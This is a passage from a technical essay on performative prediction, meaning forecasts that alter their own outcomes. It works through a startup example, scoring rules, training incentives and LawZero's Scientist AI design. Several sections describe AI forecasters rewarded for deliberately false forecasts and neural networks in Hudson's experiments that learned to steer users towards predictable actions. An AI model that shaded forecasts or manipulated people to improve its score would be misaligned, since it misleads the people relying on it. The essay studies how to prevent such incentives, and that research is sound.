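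Choosing the forecast closest to the baseline also makes the answer sensitive to small errors. The choice switches from 0.1 to 0.8 once the baseline passes 0.45, the midpoint between them. If the true baseline were 0.4 and developers estimated it from 96 erased forecasts, the standard error would be five percentage points, and their estimate would exceed 0.45 about one time in six. They would then publish 0.8 instead of 0.1, and this sampling error would make the startup eight times as likely to succeed.

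### Returning after a nudge

Taken literally, invariance to small changes means that a slightly different forecast would lead to exactly the same outcome, which requires a slope of zero. The startup's slope is always at least 0.16, so no forecast passes this test, whether or not it is self-consistent.

A weaker test lets the forecaster correct the change. Suppose the forecaster has been announcing 0.1 for companies like this one and by mistake announces 0.12. The chance of success becomes 0.11. The forecaster sees that result and announces 0.11 for the next group, and the chance becomes 0.105. Each round removes about half of the remaining error, because the slope is about a half. Around 0.9, each round removes about a fifth, but around 0.8, each round makes the error about a sixth larger, so the forecasts move further away.

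Re-forecasting returns to a self-consistent forecast after a small enough change if the slope at that forecast is between −1 and 1. The forecasts 0.1 and 0.9 are stable by this test, and 0.8 is not. The test therefore rules out 0.8 but doesn't decide between 0.1 and 0.9, which is the choice that matters most to the founder.

Re-forecasting does lead to a single answer if somebody supplies a starting point.

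| First forecast | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.1 |
| 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.1 |
| 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.9 |
| 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.9 |

The path from 0.40 gives the same answers as the series of backup oracles and ends at 0.1, as did raising the forecast's weight from zero. All forecasts below 0.8 eventually lead to 0.1, and all forecasts above 0.8 lead to 0.9. The unstable forecast of 0.8 is therefore important, even though no forecaster would settle on it, because it separates the starting points that end in failure from those that end in success.

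Oesterheld and colleagues see a safety advantage in having the starting forecast determine which honest forecast an AI system reaches. A system that repeatedly adjusts its forecast to the latest results ends up with an honest one, without choosing among the honest forecasts to suit a goal. That is a reasonable point about the system, but it doesn't cover the developers, who choose the starting forecast and can make the founder's forecast end at 0.1 or 0.9 by starting it at 0.79 or 0.81.

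Chance can also decide where repeated forecasts end up. Suppose the forecaster starts at 0.81 and uses the success rate of 1,000 comparable companies as the next forecast. The true chance of success is about 0.812, but the observed rate will be below 0.8 about 18% of the time, and later forecasts will then tend towards 0.1. A similar error near 0.1 would do little harm because later rounds would shrink it.

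The table also assumes that investors forget earlier forecasts. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that in the standard theory, people respond to each new model as if it were the first. Investors who had watched the forecasts fall from 0.40 to 0.31 to 0.23 might respond to the trend as well as to the latest number. A system could avoid this by working through the rounds privately and publishing only the last number, but it would need the reaction function in advance.

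### From a path to a range

Heitzig uses the same path to support his proposal that the system report a range. He proves that his rule for intervals gives everything between the baseline and the end of the re-forecasting path if the reaction function is continuous and never slopes downwards, and if announcing a range never moves the outcome further than announcing some single number in that range would. For the startup, the reported range would be 0.1 to 0.4.

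His own version of the startup breaks the last condition, because he assumes that a vague answer unsettles the founder and pulls the chance of success back towards 0.4. Without the restriction to intervals, his rule then gives every value from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40. A variant that must include every self-consistent forecast gives the interval from 0.1 to 0.9. The founder can see from this wider range that success is possible, while the narrower set leaves out the forecasts that a person starting from 0.4 would never reach.

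Heitzig considers and rejects ending the range at the stable forecast nearest the baseline. For the startup, that rule would switch from 0.1 to 0.9 when the baseline passed 0.5, the midpoint between them, even though nothing happens to the company at that point. With a baseline of 0.6, the rule would give 0.9, although re-forecasting from 0.6 leads to 0.1. He also objects that choosing the nearest forecast means pursuing a goal that wasn't part of the founder's question.

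### Performative stability

Machine-learning researchers use "stable" in a different sense. In 2020 Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, with Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, called a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data that result from its use produces the same model. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this is the same as self-consistency for a probability forecast under a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one whose expected score is highest only when the forecast equals the true probability. So 0.8 is performatively stable, because a forecaster who announces exactly 0.8 will see 80% of the companies succeed and have no reason to change the number. Any error, however small, would still start a drift away from it.

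The 2020 paper also proves when repeated retraining leads to a single stable model. The formula that penalises errors must be smooth and sufficiently curved, and the data must not respond too strongly to the model. For a single probability and squared error, the last condition means the reaction function's slope must stay between −1 and 1 for every forecast. The fictional companies meet this condition, with a slope of 0.6 everywhere, but the startup does not, because its slope reaches about 1.33 near a forecast of 0.66.

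This condition concerns all the possible forecasts, so a forecaster can use it to check whether retraining alone will settle the question, but not to choose among 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. If the slope stays within the limits everywhere, there is exactly one self-consistent forecast, and retraining leads to it from any starting point. Otherwise, there may be several such forecasts or none, and retraining may never settle, as happened with the heart attack scores.

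Perdomo's randomized forecasts do not need this limit on the slope. In his procedure, a learning algorithm forecasts cases one at a time and adjusts its rule after each outcome so that past errors cancel out across a set of chosen tests, such as the average error for low forecasts. The finished forecaster keeps every version of the rule and picks one at random for each new case. After n cases, the remaining error is roughly proportional to 1/√n.

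Perdomo concludes that such algorithms naturally lead to stability. Stability is therefore the easiest of these definitions to train for, since developers need only the outcomes of published forecasts. But it doesn't answer the founder's question, because a forecaster who always announces 0.1 and one who always announces 0.9 would both pass every test of this kind.

Economists who study learning use a related condition called expectational stability. In the theory, developed by George Evans and Seppo Honkapohja, people revise their forecasts only part of the way towards the latest result. If the revisions are small enough, a self-consistent forecast in a one-variable model is stable whenever the reaction function's slope there is below 1, however negative it is. For example, the hospital whose scores alternated between 10% and 40% has a self-consistent score of 25%, where the slope is −1.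 If the hospital moved each score only halfway towards the latest outcomes, its scores would go from 50% to 30% to 25% and stay there.

The two conditions agree for the startup because all three slopes are positive. McCallum's argument that people can learn the minimal solution depends on a condition of the same kind, and he made it for well-formulated linear models. That restriction matters because in the startup's nonlinear model, people can learn either of two opposite forecasts.

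### Stable forecasts that decide the outcome

The main objection to both rules is that a small change to a forecast can have little effect even when the choice between forecasts has a large one. Suppose investors fund a company only if its published chance of success is at least 0.5, and companies succeed with probability 0.9 if funded and 0.1 if not. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 are then both self-consistent. Raising 0.1 to 0.2 or lowering 0.9 to 0.8 doesn't change the company's chance of success, so the slope at both forecasts is zero and both pass the strict test that every startup forecast failed. Yet publishing 0.9 instead of 0.1 raises the company's chance of success by 80 percentage points.

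A slope of zero does not even guarantee that a true forecast exists. At the school that helped every pupil with a forecast below 0.5, slightly changing a forecast of 0.3 or 0.7 would not change the results, but no forecast was self-consistent.

It is also not enough for re-forecasting to lead to the same place from every start. In Perdomo's example, the chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is at most 0.5, and one point below it otherwise. Re-forecasting moves the forecast towards 0.5 one point at a time and then keeps it within a point of 0.5. If a forecaster announced 0.5 half the time and slightly more the other half, the event would happen half the time.

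In the records, the event would look much like a fair coin toss that the forecaster had described well. Perdomo warns that such data can make it look as though the forecasts had no influence. But the chance was about 50% because the forecaster kept forecasting about 50%. A forecast of 0 would have made it 1%, and a forecast of 1 would have made it 99%.

The missing comparison is with having no forecast. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) separates the effect of replacing a model with its retrained successor from the effect of using a model at all. It points out that the 2020 framework cannot define the second effect because it omits the case without a model. Retraining the startup's forecast changes nothing at 0.1 or 0.9, but compared with no forecast, publishing 0.1 lowers the chance of success by 30 percentage points and publishing 0.9 raises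 it by 50.

The same study shows that whether a forecast survives retraining depends on what the model is retrained to predict. If developers always retrain it to predict what would happen without the model, and can correct their data for its influence, the baseline forecast is also stable. Each round of retraining would then produce the startup's 0.4 again, even though that forecast is false whenever anyone publishes it.

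A forecaster could instead measure dependence across the whole range of possible forecasts. The startup's chance of success rises from 0.05 after a forecast of 0 to 0.95 after a forecast of 1, a spread of 90 percentage points. This spread is a fair measure of the forecaster's power over the company, and investors might want to see it beside any forecast. But it is the same whichever forecast is published, so it can't help the forecaster choose one.

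### Measuring the slope with random nudges

Developers can check whether 0.1 is self-consistent using only the results of companies that received that forecast. Kehrenberg and colleagues make the same point about performative stability, which developers can verify with data collected after deploying a single model. Estimating the slope takes more work because developers have to compare results after different forecasts.

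Existing records usually don't provide that comparison. If one company received a forecast of 0.08 and another 0.12, the second probably had a better product, and its higher chance of success would reflect that as well as the forecast. Developers can separate the two effects by taking companies for which they would have announced 0.1 and randomly assigning some a forecast of 0.08 and the rest 0.12. The random assignment doesn't depend on the product, so any systematic difference in success comes from the forecasts.

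According to the startup's reaction function, 9.0% of the first group and 11.0% of the second would succeed. Dividing this two-percentage-point difference by the four-point gap between the forecasts gives a slope of about 0.5. But the developers see only successes and failures, and a two-point difference is easy to miss. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, they need about 3,600 comparable companies in each group.

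They would then know that the slope is not zero. But 0.1 is stable only if the slope is below 1, which they would have to check separately. That takes about the same effort here, because 0.49 is about as far from 1 as from 0. It takes much more at the other self-consistent forecasts, where the slopes are closer to 1.

| Forecasts compared | Slope at the midpoint | What the test should show | Companies per group |
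|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 and 0.12 | 0.49 | slope above 0 | about 3,600 |
| 0.08 and 0.12 | 0.49 | slope below 1 | about 3,500 |
| 0.88 and 0.92 | 0.79 | slope below 1 | about 21,000 |
| 0.78 and 0.82 | 1.17 | slope above 1 | about 58,000 |

Larger nudges require a smaller sample. Comparing 0.06 with 0.14 doubles the gap and cuts the first figure in the table to about 900, but it makes the published forecasts less accurate and the results less informative about what happens close to 0.1. Even nudges of two points make the forecasts slightly false, since founders who hear 0.08 have a chance of 0.09, and those who hear 0.12 have a chance of 0.11. The developers would have to announce thousands of these forecasts to test whether a true forecast is stable.

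Perdomo's random forecaster could supply some nudges without modification, since it already picks among different versions of its rule for the same kind of company. But its forecasts may be too close together to reveal much. Publication can also hide the differences between forecasts. If a newspaper rounds to the nearest ten percentage points, its readers will see 10% both for companies with a forecast of 0.08 and for those with a forecast of 0.12. If investors know that the forecaster adds random changes, they may ignore small differences they would otherwise have acted on. And if they have a fixed sum to invest, money that moves to a company with a forecast of 0.12 may come from one with a forecast of 0.08, so the experiment would exaggerate the effect of raising every forecast together.

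Small changes to a forecast of 0.1 will never reveal that 0.9 is also self-consistent, however many companies take part. An experiment that randomly told founders either 0.1 or 0.9 would reveal it, even with only ten comparable companies in each group, because about one company would succeed in the first group and about nine in the second. Every forecast would be accurate once published, and the random assignment would have largely decided which founders succeeded.

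## Scoring a predictor after publication: what training then rewards

Developers can use random nudges to learn how an outcome responds to a forecast, but they also need a score to train the system. Suppose they publish every forecast for companies like the startup, wait to see which succeed, and score the forecasts with the Brier score. As with the epidemic forecasts, the expected penalty is the variance of the outcome, g(p)(1 − g(p)), plus the squared error, (p − g(p))². The figures below are new calculations from Heitzig's reaction function.

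| Published forecast | Chance of success afterwards | Variance | Squared error | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |

Forecasts of 0 and 1 tie for the lowest penalty, but both are false. A system that minimised this penalty would tell the founder that she was certain to fail or certain to succeed, and it would be wrong one time in twenty. The two forecasts score equally well even though her chance of success is 5% after a forecast of 0 and 95% after a forecast of 1.

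Neither 0 nor 1 is the baseline forecast or a self-consistent one. The startup's chance responds least to small changes in the forecast when the forecast is 1, but a forecast of 0 scores just as well without that property.

The logarithmic score, which developers use to train large language models, imposes an infinite penalty if the startup fails after a forecast of 1. The best-scoring forecast is therefore below 1, but it is still false. It is about 0.975, and the startup succeeds about 94% of the time after that forecast.

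A false forecast can score better than a self-consistent one only if it makes the outcome easier to predict. That can't happen for Company 20, one of the fictional companies, because its profit follows exactly from the forecast. There is no variance to reduce, and the self-consistent forecast of 10.5 gets a perfect score.

### Why a small error pays

Suppose the forecaster announces 0.91 instead of 0.9. The startup's chance of success rises to about 0.908, and the small mismatch adds about 0.000005 to the expected penalty. But the outcome's lower variance reduces the penalty by about 0.006. Near a self-consistent forecast, the penalty for a small error grows with the error's square, while the reduction from lower variance grows in proportion to the error. Under the Brier score, a self-consistent forecast between 0 and 1 can therefore be the best one only if it is exactly 0.5 or if the slope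 of the chance as a function of the forecast is zero there.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version. For any smooth, strictly proper scoring rule, if the reaction function is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, then with probability one no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both self-consistent and best-scoring. They also show that for every such rule the problem can arise even when there is only one self-consistent forecast and people's reactions dampen any change to it.

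For example, suppose an event has a self-consistent forecast of 0.8, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the event's probability by a quarter of a point. Under the Brier score, the forecast with the best expected score is 0.95, which raises the probability to about 0.84. Its expected penalty is 0.149, compared with 0.16 for the self-consistent forecast. Under the logarithmic score, the best-scoring forecast is about 0.87, which raises the probability to about 0.82.

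Oesterheld and colleagues also give limits on this error. For a yes-or-no event under the Brier score, it is at most the slope times the forecast's distance from 0.5. The example reaches that limit, since 0.25 × 0.45 is about 0.11. Under the logarithmic score, the error is at most about 22% of the slope. A forecaster with little influence therefore can't gain by being badly wrong.

A simulation explored how large the errors might be with more outcomes. It generated 1,000 random linear reaction functions for events with five possible outcomes and found the best forecast under the Brier score for 948 of them. The average distance between that forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, and the median was 0.076. A distance of 0.10 could mean overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven. The average distance between the best forecast and the self-consistent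 forecast was 0.15. Sizeable errors were common in the simulation, but its reaction functions were not measured in a real market.

The consequences can be much worse when a decision depends on whether the forecast crosses a threshold. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Some patients have a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. No single forecast for these patients matches the risk that results from it, and the best-scoring one is exactly 70%, the highest that does not trigger extra care. Its expected Brier penalty is 0.13, while any forecast above 70% has an expected penalty of at least 0.41. The best-scoring forecast therefore leads to about 90 deaths per hundred of these patients, instead of about 20 with extra care.

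### Scoring rules that nearly work

For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that make the error arbitrarily small if the developers know an upper limit on the slope. Under these rules, the penalty for a given misstatement grows exponentially with the forecast, so the predictor never gains enough from shifting the outcome to justify more than a tiny error.

The drawback is that accuracy matters far more for some forecasts than for others. If the slope never exceeds 0.25 and the developers want errors of at most one percentage point, the rule must penalize a small misstatement near 0.8 about three million times as heavily as the same misstatement near 0.2. A system trained this way might learn very little about unlikely events. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule achieving such small errors must have stakes that vary exponentially.

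These rules are meant to produce self-consistent forecasts, but they also determine which self-consistent forecast scores best. For a yes-or-no event, it is always the highest or the lowest available. An exponential rule steep enough for the startup leads to a forecast slightly above 0.9, and the mirror-image rule leads to one slightly below 0.1. Whoever picks the scoring rule therefore decides whether the founder will probably succeed.

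With three or more outcomes, even this repair fails. Suppose the startup can fail, survive or grow rapidly. A forecast can be wrong in a direction that hardly affects its score, while the error shifts the real probabilities in a direction that improves the score. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for any limit on the forecast's influence, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. At best, the error shrinks in proportion to the influence.

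Chan's earlier paper, *Scoring rules for performative binary prediction* (2022), also studied yes-or-no forecasts that affect their outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues say it covers only particular forms of the reaction function.

### Treating the outcome as fixed

Many ordinary training methods never reward the false forecasts of 0 and 1. After each outcome, they adjust the system slightly in the direction that would have reduced its penalty for that outcome. If the system announces 0.9 and the startup fails, the adjustment lowers the forecast nine times as far as a success would have raised it. If there are nine successes for each failure at that forecast, the adjustments cancel out and the forecast stays at 0.9. More generally, the average adjustment is proportional to g(p) − p, which is zero only when the forecast is self-consistent.

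This method treats the outcome as a fixed fact, although a different forecast might have changed it. Programmers call this a stop-gradient because the calculation leaves out the forecast's influence on the outcome. The forum post *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* applies the idea to an oracle whose beliefs about the world depend on its own forecast. Developers who train on real outcomes usually leave this influence out without trying to, since they have no formula for how investors react.

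Learning by trial and error does take into account the forecast's influence on the outcome. A system might try slightly higher and lower forecasts and move towards whichever score better. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that several reinforcement learning methods have this effect. The two kinds of training can lead to opposite results for the startup.

| First forecast | Outcome treated as fixed | Trial and error under the Brier score |
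|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0.9 | 1 |

When training treats the outcome as fixed, the dividing line is 0.8, as it was for repeated re-forecasting. When training uses trial and error, the line is about 0.56. A founder whose system starts at 0.7 would have a 10% chance of success if the developers used the honest method (treating the outcome as fixed) and a 95% chance if they used the dishonest one (trial and error).

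Two other approaches in the paper also aim at self-consistency. One measures regret, which is how much better an expert would have scored on the same outcomes. A system that always announces 0.9 has no regret, because an expert who saw the 90% success rate would also have said 0.9. It would have regret if the comparison let the expert's forecasts change the outcomes, because the expert could then announce 1 and score better. The other approach uses a prediction market, whose price comes close to a self-consistent forecast if no single trader has much influence on it.

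Blocking the influence inside the training calculation may not be enough if developers also select among systems by score. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike called this kind of problem a hidden incentive in their 2020 paper, *Hidden incentives for auto-induced distributional shift*, where the shift is a change in the data caused by a system's own outputs. Oesterheld and colleagues cite the paper when they describe searching for the best training settings by comparing total scores over a period of use. Hudson cites it for population-based training, in which developers run many systems at once and copy the ones that score best.

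Suppose developers train several copies of the startup forecaster, all starting at 1. Most correct their errors quickly and settle at 0.9, where the expected penalty is 0.09 per company. One copy has such a low learning rate that it stays close to 1, where the penalty is about 0.05. No single adjustment rewarded it for influencing anyone, but developers would select it if they chose the copy with the lowest penalty. To avoid this, they would have to choose settings without comparing scores on published forecasts.

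### Making forecasters compete

Hudson wants conditional forecasts instead of a single self-consistent number. Under ordinary scoring, the forecaster in the epidemic example could get a better score by exaggerating the danger of distancing. Hudson's solution is to ask at least two forecasters and score each on its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, measured on the option the government actually takes.

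Suppose two forecasters know that the chance of many cases is 0.2 with distancing and 0.9 without. For each option, the government uses only the more favourable forecast. If both falsely report 0.95 with distancing, the government does nothing, both are right about what follows, and their scores are zero. Either could do better by reporting 0.2, because the government would then impose distancing and the honest forecaster would beat its rival by 0.75², or about 0.56.

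A forecaster doesn't gain by understating the chance either. If one forecaster claims that the chance without distancing is only 0.1, the government believes it and does nothing. The claim is wrong by 0.8, and the forecaster loses by 0.64. The variance of the outcome adds the same amount to both forecasters' penalties and cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so neither gains from steering the government towards a more predictable option. Boeken and colleagues removed the variance by estimating it from several outcomes, but here one outcome is enough.

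Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, meaning a set of reports where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own, the government takes the option it would have chosen with full knowledge. The scorer doesn't need to know what the government wants. A second theorem shows that zero-sum scoring is essentially the only kind that works. If a rule treats all outcomes alike and makes honest forecasts of the chosen option optimal whatever the decision-maker's preferences, it must be zero-sum, apart from a term that depends only on the competitors' forecasts. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

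The forecast for the rejected option is still only weakly checked. In the epidemic example, both forecasters could report 0.5 for the option without distancing, and neither would lose anything. Hudson suggests choosing at random among the options the government would be willing to take, which rewards honesty about all of them. Unlike some earlier methods, this does not require occasionally trying disastrous options, but it does not ensure honest forecasts about options the government would never choose.

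Each option also has to be specific. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, the forecast might still influence which meal they choose there. More detail means more options, but Hudson shows that repeatedly halving the list finds the best one without losing the predictor's incentive to be honest, so a thousand options would take about ten comparisons.

The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. Another network, with random settings, determined the true probabilities. A simulated user usually chose actions with high predicted value. Hudson made the training calculation account for the forecast's effect on the user's choice, so that the networks would have an incentive to manipulate that choice.

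Without competition, the networks became better at predicting the outcomes of the actions users chose. Their accuracy across all eight actions improved at first but then fell sharply. They had learned to steer users towards predictable actions, and users' results stopped improving. Networks that competed with a copy of themselves became more accurate across all the actions, and users continued to benefit.

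In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to manipulate. Competition between two slightly different versions of a network reduced the manipulation faster and further than simply removing the incentive. Competition with an exact copy did about as well as removing the incentive, because the two methods make nearly identical adjustments. The experiments show that competition can counteract an incentive a researcher has built in, but not how often such an incentive arises in practice or whether the method works on real data. Hudson names testing on real data as a next step.

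The theorems do not cover a single published number, but the startup example suggests what the same score would do in that case. Suppose two systems forecast the startup's chance of success and investors respond to the average. If both announce 0.9, neither wins. If one switches to 0.1, the average falls to 0.5 and the startup's chance to about 0.42. That is closer to 0.1 than to 0.9, so the system that switched wins. By the same calculation, a forecast of 0.1 beats every alternative. Competition would therefore select one self-consistent forecast, 0.1, without using the baseline. This depends on investors following a simple average, and it would leave the founder with a 10% chance of success.

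### What unread records leave open

Developers could avoid all these incentives by training only on old records of companies about which nobody had published a forecast. If 40% of companies like the startup succeeded in those records, a well-trained system will forecast 0.4 for them, but developers can't tell from this what it will forecast when investors will read the answer.

| Rule the system may have learned | Forecast for an old record | Published forecast for the startup |
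|---|---|---|
| Forecast as if nobody will read the answer | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Give a forecast that is true once published | 0.4 | 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 |
| Give the forecast with the best Brier score | 0.4 | 0 or 1 |

No forecast could have affected the companies in the old records, so all three rules give the same answers and earn the same scores. Adding more records of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the rules. The developers may have wanted the first rule, but the data don't favour it over the others. Hudson lists this ambiguity among the ways a system could come to influence outcomes without anyone training it to.

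Oesterheld and colleagues describe how a system trained on history might end up with the second rule. It may never have learned to consider its own influence when choosing a forecast, but it could still know how investors respond to forecasts. If it keeps adjusting its forecast to fit that knowledge, it can stop only when the forecast is self-consistent.

Developers can keep the outcomes of published forecasts out of training, so that training never rewards the system for influencing outcomes. But a capable system could still learn about self-fulfilling forecasts from history books that describe bank runs, and work out that publishing an answer of 0.9 would make it come true. The training signal determines which rules score well on the training cases, but several rules can do so and still give different answers on new cases.

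One reply is that knowing about an effect does not give a system a reason to exploit it. Bengio and colleagues build on this distinction in what they call consequence-invariant training, where the effects of published forecasts never serve as a reward. The reply is strongest against the third rule, since a system must compare the scores of different forecasts to reach 0 or 1, and training on old records never rewards that comparison. It is weaker against the second, because a system can reach a self-consistent forecast just by trying to be accurate.

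A better reply is to train on different data, the erased forecasts that the counterfactual oracle uses. Nobody reads these either, but they can separate the first two rules because the system has to answer before the draw, when it still expects publication. Under the second rule it would say 0.1 or 0.9, but after an erasure the startup would succeed 40% of the time. The expected Brier penalty would be 0.33 or 0.49, compared with 0.24 for an answer of 0.4. Training on enough erased cases would therefore favour the first rule, at least for questions like those in the training set.

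Developers who want the second rule can include records of published forecasts and treat the outcomes as fixed. A forecast of 0.4 then shows up as an error, because only 31% of the companies succeed. Developers can also use these records to detect the third rule, since a single success after a forecast of 0 proves that forecast wrong. But they can't tell from the records which of the three self-consistent forecasts the system will choose for a new kind of company. Oesterheld and colleagues also caution that even a system with the right incentives in training may pursue a different objective on new predictions.

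No published experiment appears to have tested which of these rules a large language model follows when it expects people to read its forecast. A simple experiment would describe the startup and the reaction function to the model, then ask for a forecast that the investors will see. Answers of 0.4, 0.9 and 1 would indicate different rules. But a model given the reaction function may treat the question as a math problem, and its answer might not predict how it forecasts for a real company, where it would have to infer on its own that investors will react.

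## Scientist AI: keeping the forecast's consequences out of training

Training on unread records can't determine what a system should publish, because "How likely is the startup to succeed?" doesn't specify which forecast the investors will have read. Developers can add the forecast to the question, as in "How likely is the startup to succeed if the system publishes 0.4?" The answer is 0.31 if the system publishes 0.4 and 0.9 if it publishes 0.9. Each version of the question has one correct answer, and together the answers make up the reaction function g.

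In Scientist AI, a design from the Montreal nonprofit LawZero, one system is trained on questions of this kind and a separate program decides what to publish. In the most detailed specification, Bengio and colleagues call the trained system the Predictor and the separate program the Scaffold.

### A question with one right answer

The Predictor learns from a fixed set of records. Its developers begin with a prior, which gives some weight to every causal model of the world and more weight to those with shorter descriptions. Bayes' rule then raises the weight of models that explain the records well. The updated weights are called the posterior, and the Predictor's target is the average of all the models' answers under these weights. Once the developers have fixed the prior and the records, each question has exactly one target answer, provided its premise has a nonzero probability.

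For a forecast that people will read, the question has the form

P(y | x, do(publish q)),

meaning the probability of y, given x, if somebody sets the published forecast to q from outside. Suppose that half of all startups have a sound product and succeed 70% of the time, while the rest succeed 10% of the time, and that nobody reacts to forecasts at all. An earlier forecaster announced 0.9 only for sound products. A system that treats the announcement as evidence will conclude that startups with a forecast of 0.9 succeed 70% of the time, and the forecast will seem to have raised their chances. With the forecast set from outside, the probability of a sound product stays at one half and the chance of success stays at 40%. Bengio and colleagues accordingly require that setting a forecast change only the Predictor's probabilities for later events.

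The records include many forecasts. Before training, developers rewrite the records to separate facts from claims, so that an analyst's forecast becomes "this analyst announced 0.9 on this date". That statement is true even if the forecast was wrong, so the Predictor can learn what followed the announcement without treating the forecast as true.

LawZero's researchers started with a different question. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, from 2025, suggested asking the system what would happen if someone deleted its answer, then having a second copy judge whether revealing the answer would do harm. For the startup, the first copy would answer 0.4, and the second could warn that publishing 0.4 lowers the chance to 0.31.

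Heitzig attributes the same preference for counterfactual questions to a LawZero report from March 2026, and objects that a reader of the answer knows the premise is false. But in *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) use a different counterfactual question from the one about deletion. In training, they ask how likely an event would be if the system gave the answer q, and repeat the question with other values of q. In each imagined case people would still read the answer, so Heitzig's objection applies to the 2025 proposal but not to this one, which is close to the later specification. Fornasiere and colleagues add that getting accurate answers to such questions remains an open problem.

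### Choosing what to publish

The Predictor's answers describe what each forecast would do, so somebody still has to pick one. Bengio and colleagues give the Scaffold a consistency condition,

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q)),

where Q is the Predictor's estimate. A forecast passes if the Predictor would still give it after taking its publication into account. This is self-consistency, with the estimated reaction function in place of the true one, so 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 all pass for the startup if the estimates are right.

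If no forecast passes, the Scaffold can choose one that comes close, but the forecast with the smallest error can lead to a good outcome or a bad one. At the school that helps every pupil with a forecast below 0.5, announcing exactly 0.5 gives the smallest error, 0.1, but the pupil gets no help and graduates with probability 0.4. Announcing 0.49 would give an error of 0.31, but the pupil would get help and graduate with probability 0.8. For the bridge whose owner repairs it only if the published risk exceeds 5%, announcing a risk just above 5% gives the smallest error. The owner then repairs the bridge, and the risk drops to 1%.

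If several forecasts pass, the specification requires the Scaffold to choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. Acceptable criteria include accuracy on the fixed records, the size of the remaining error and the predicted probability of a harmful event. Accuracy on the records can't separate the startup's three forecasts, because it is a property of the Predictor, which produced all three, and the remaining error is zero for each. Only the probability of harm could separate them, and it favors 0.9 if the auditors count the startup's failure as a harm. If they care only about some unrelated disaster, the three forecasts tie.

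Fornasiere and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the choice could ignore consequences, for example by picking the forecast that "commits the least about the future". They don't define this phrase, but one reading is the forecast closest to even odds, which for the startup is 0.8. This rule would double the founder's chance of success even though it ignores consequences.

### "No prediction" as an answer

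The specification also lets the Scaffold withhold a forecast by returning a special output, "noprediction". Developers can therefore ask the Predictor how likely the startup is to succeed if the Scaffold withholds the forecast. The answer is an estimate of the baseline, 0.4, that doesn't require assuming a published forecast went unread.

The specification uses this baseline in a safety check called the Guardrail. Before releasing a forecast, the Scaffold compares the probability of a harmful event after that forecast with its probability after "noprediction". It withholds the forecast if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount, which means multiplying the odds by more than a set factor. Bengio and colleagues have severe harms in mind, such as an AI system escaping human oversight, but the startup's failure can illustrate the arithmetic. With no forecast, the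 odds of failure are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. After a forecast of 0.1, they are 9, six times as high. A Guardrail that allows at most a doubling would block the forecast of 0.1 but allow forecasts of 0.8 and 0.9.

Small effects can accumulate past such a limit. If ten forecasts each multiplied the odds of the same disaster by 1.5 and their effects simply combined, they would together multiply the odds by about 58, raising a risk of 0.1% to about 5%. The specification therefore sets a second limit for the whole sequence of forecasts, measured against a policy of never releasing any. The baseline for the first limit leaves out only one forecast. Investors who have relied on the system for years could behave quite differently in the two cases.

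People can also learn something from a withheld forecast. Random erasure gives no information about the hidden answer, but if a Guardrail blocks mostly gloomy forecasts, an abstention suggests that the forecast was gloomy. If investors understood this, the startup's chance after an abstention could fall below 0.4. The Predictor could still estimate that chance correctly, but the estimate would no longer describe a world where nobody had asked. Bengio and colleagues say that their check assumes withholding is the cautious option, and that cases where withholding is itself risky need a separate analysis.

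### What training may and may not use

No score used in training may depend on the effects of a published forecast. This applies to the training objective, the rule for adjusting the Predictor and the choice among its saved versions. The choice among saved versions is included because developers can select for influence this way even if no single adjustment rewards it, as with the slow-learning copy of the startup forecaster.

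Developers may record what happened after a forecast and add it to later training data. The record would include the forecast, so the next Predictor could treat the forecast as a cause of the outcome. This improves on the hospital's retrained heart attack score, which counted the effect of treatment as low underlying risk.

The specification also sketches a training objective with two parts:

J = J_past(beliefs about the past; records) + J_future(beliefs about the future; sg(beliefs about the past)).

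Here sg is a stop-gradient, which makes the training calculation treat whatever is inside the brackets as a constant. The first part fits the Predictor's explanations to the records, and the second makes its forecasts follow from those explanations. Suppose the Predictor's explanation of the records is that investors follow the crowd. Without the stop-gradient, training could move the Predictor away from that explanation because doing so made some forecast about the future easier to fit. The stop-gradient prevents this, so only the records can change the explanation.

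The stop-gradient in the previous section had a different purpose. It was meant to make the startup forecaster converge on a self-consistent forecast. The Predictor doesn't need to converge on one, because its target is the whole reaction function.

### The random walk

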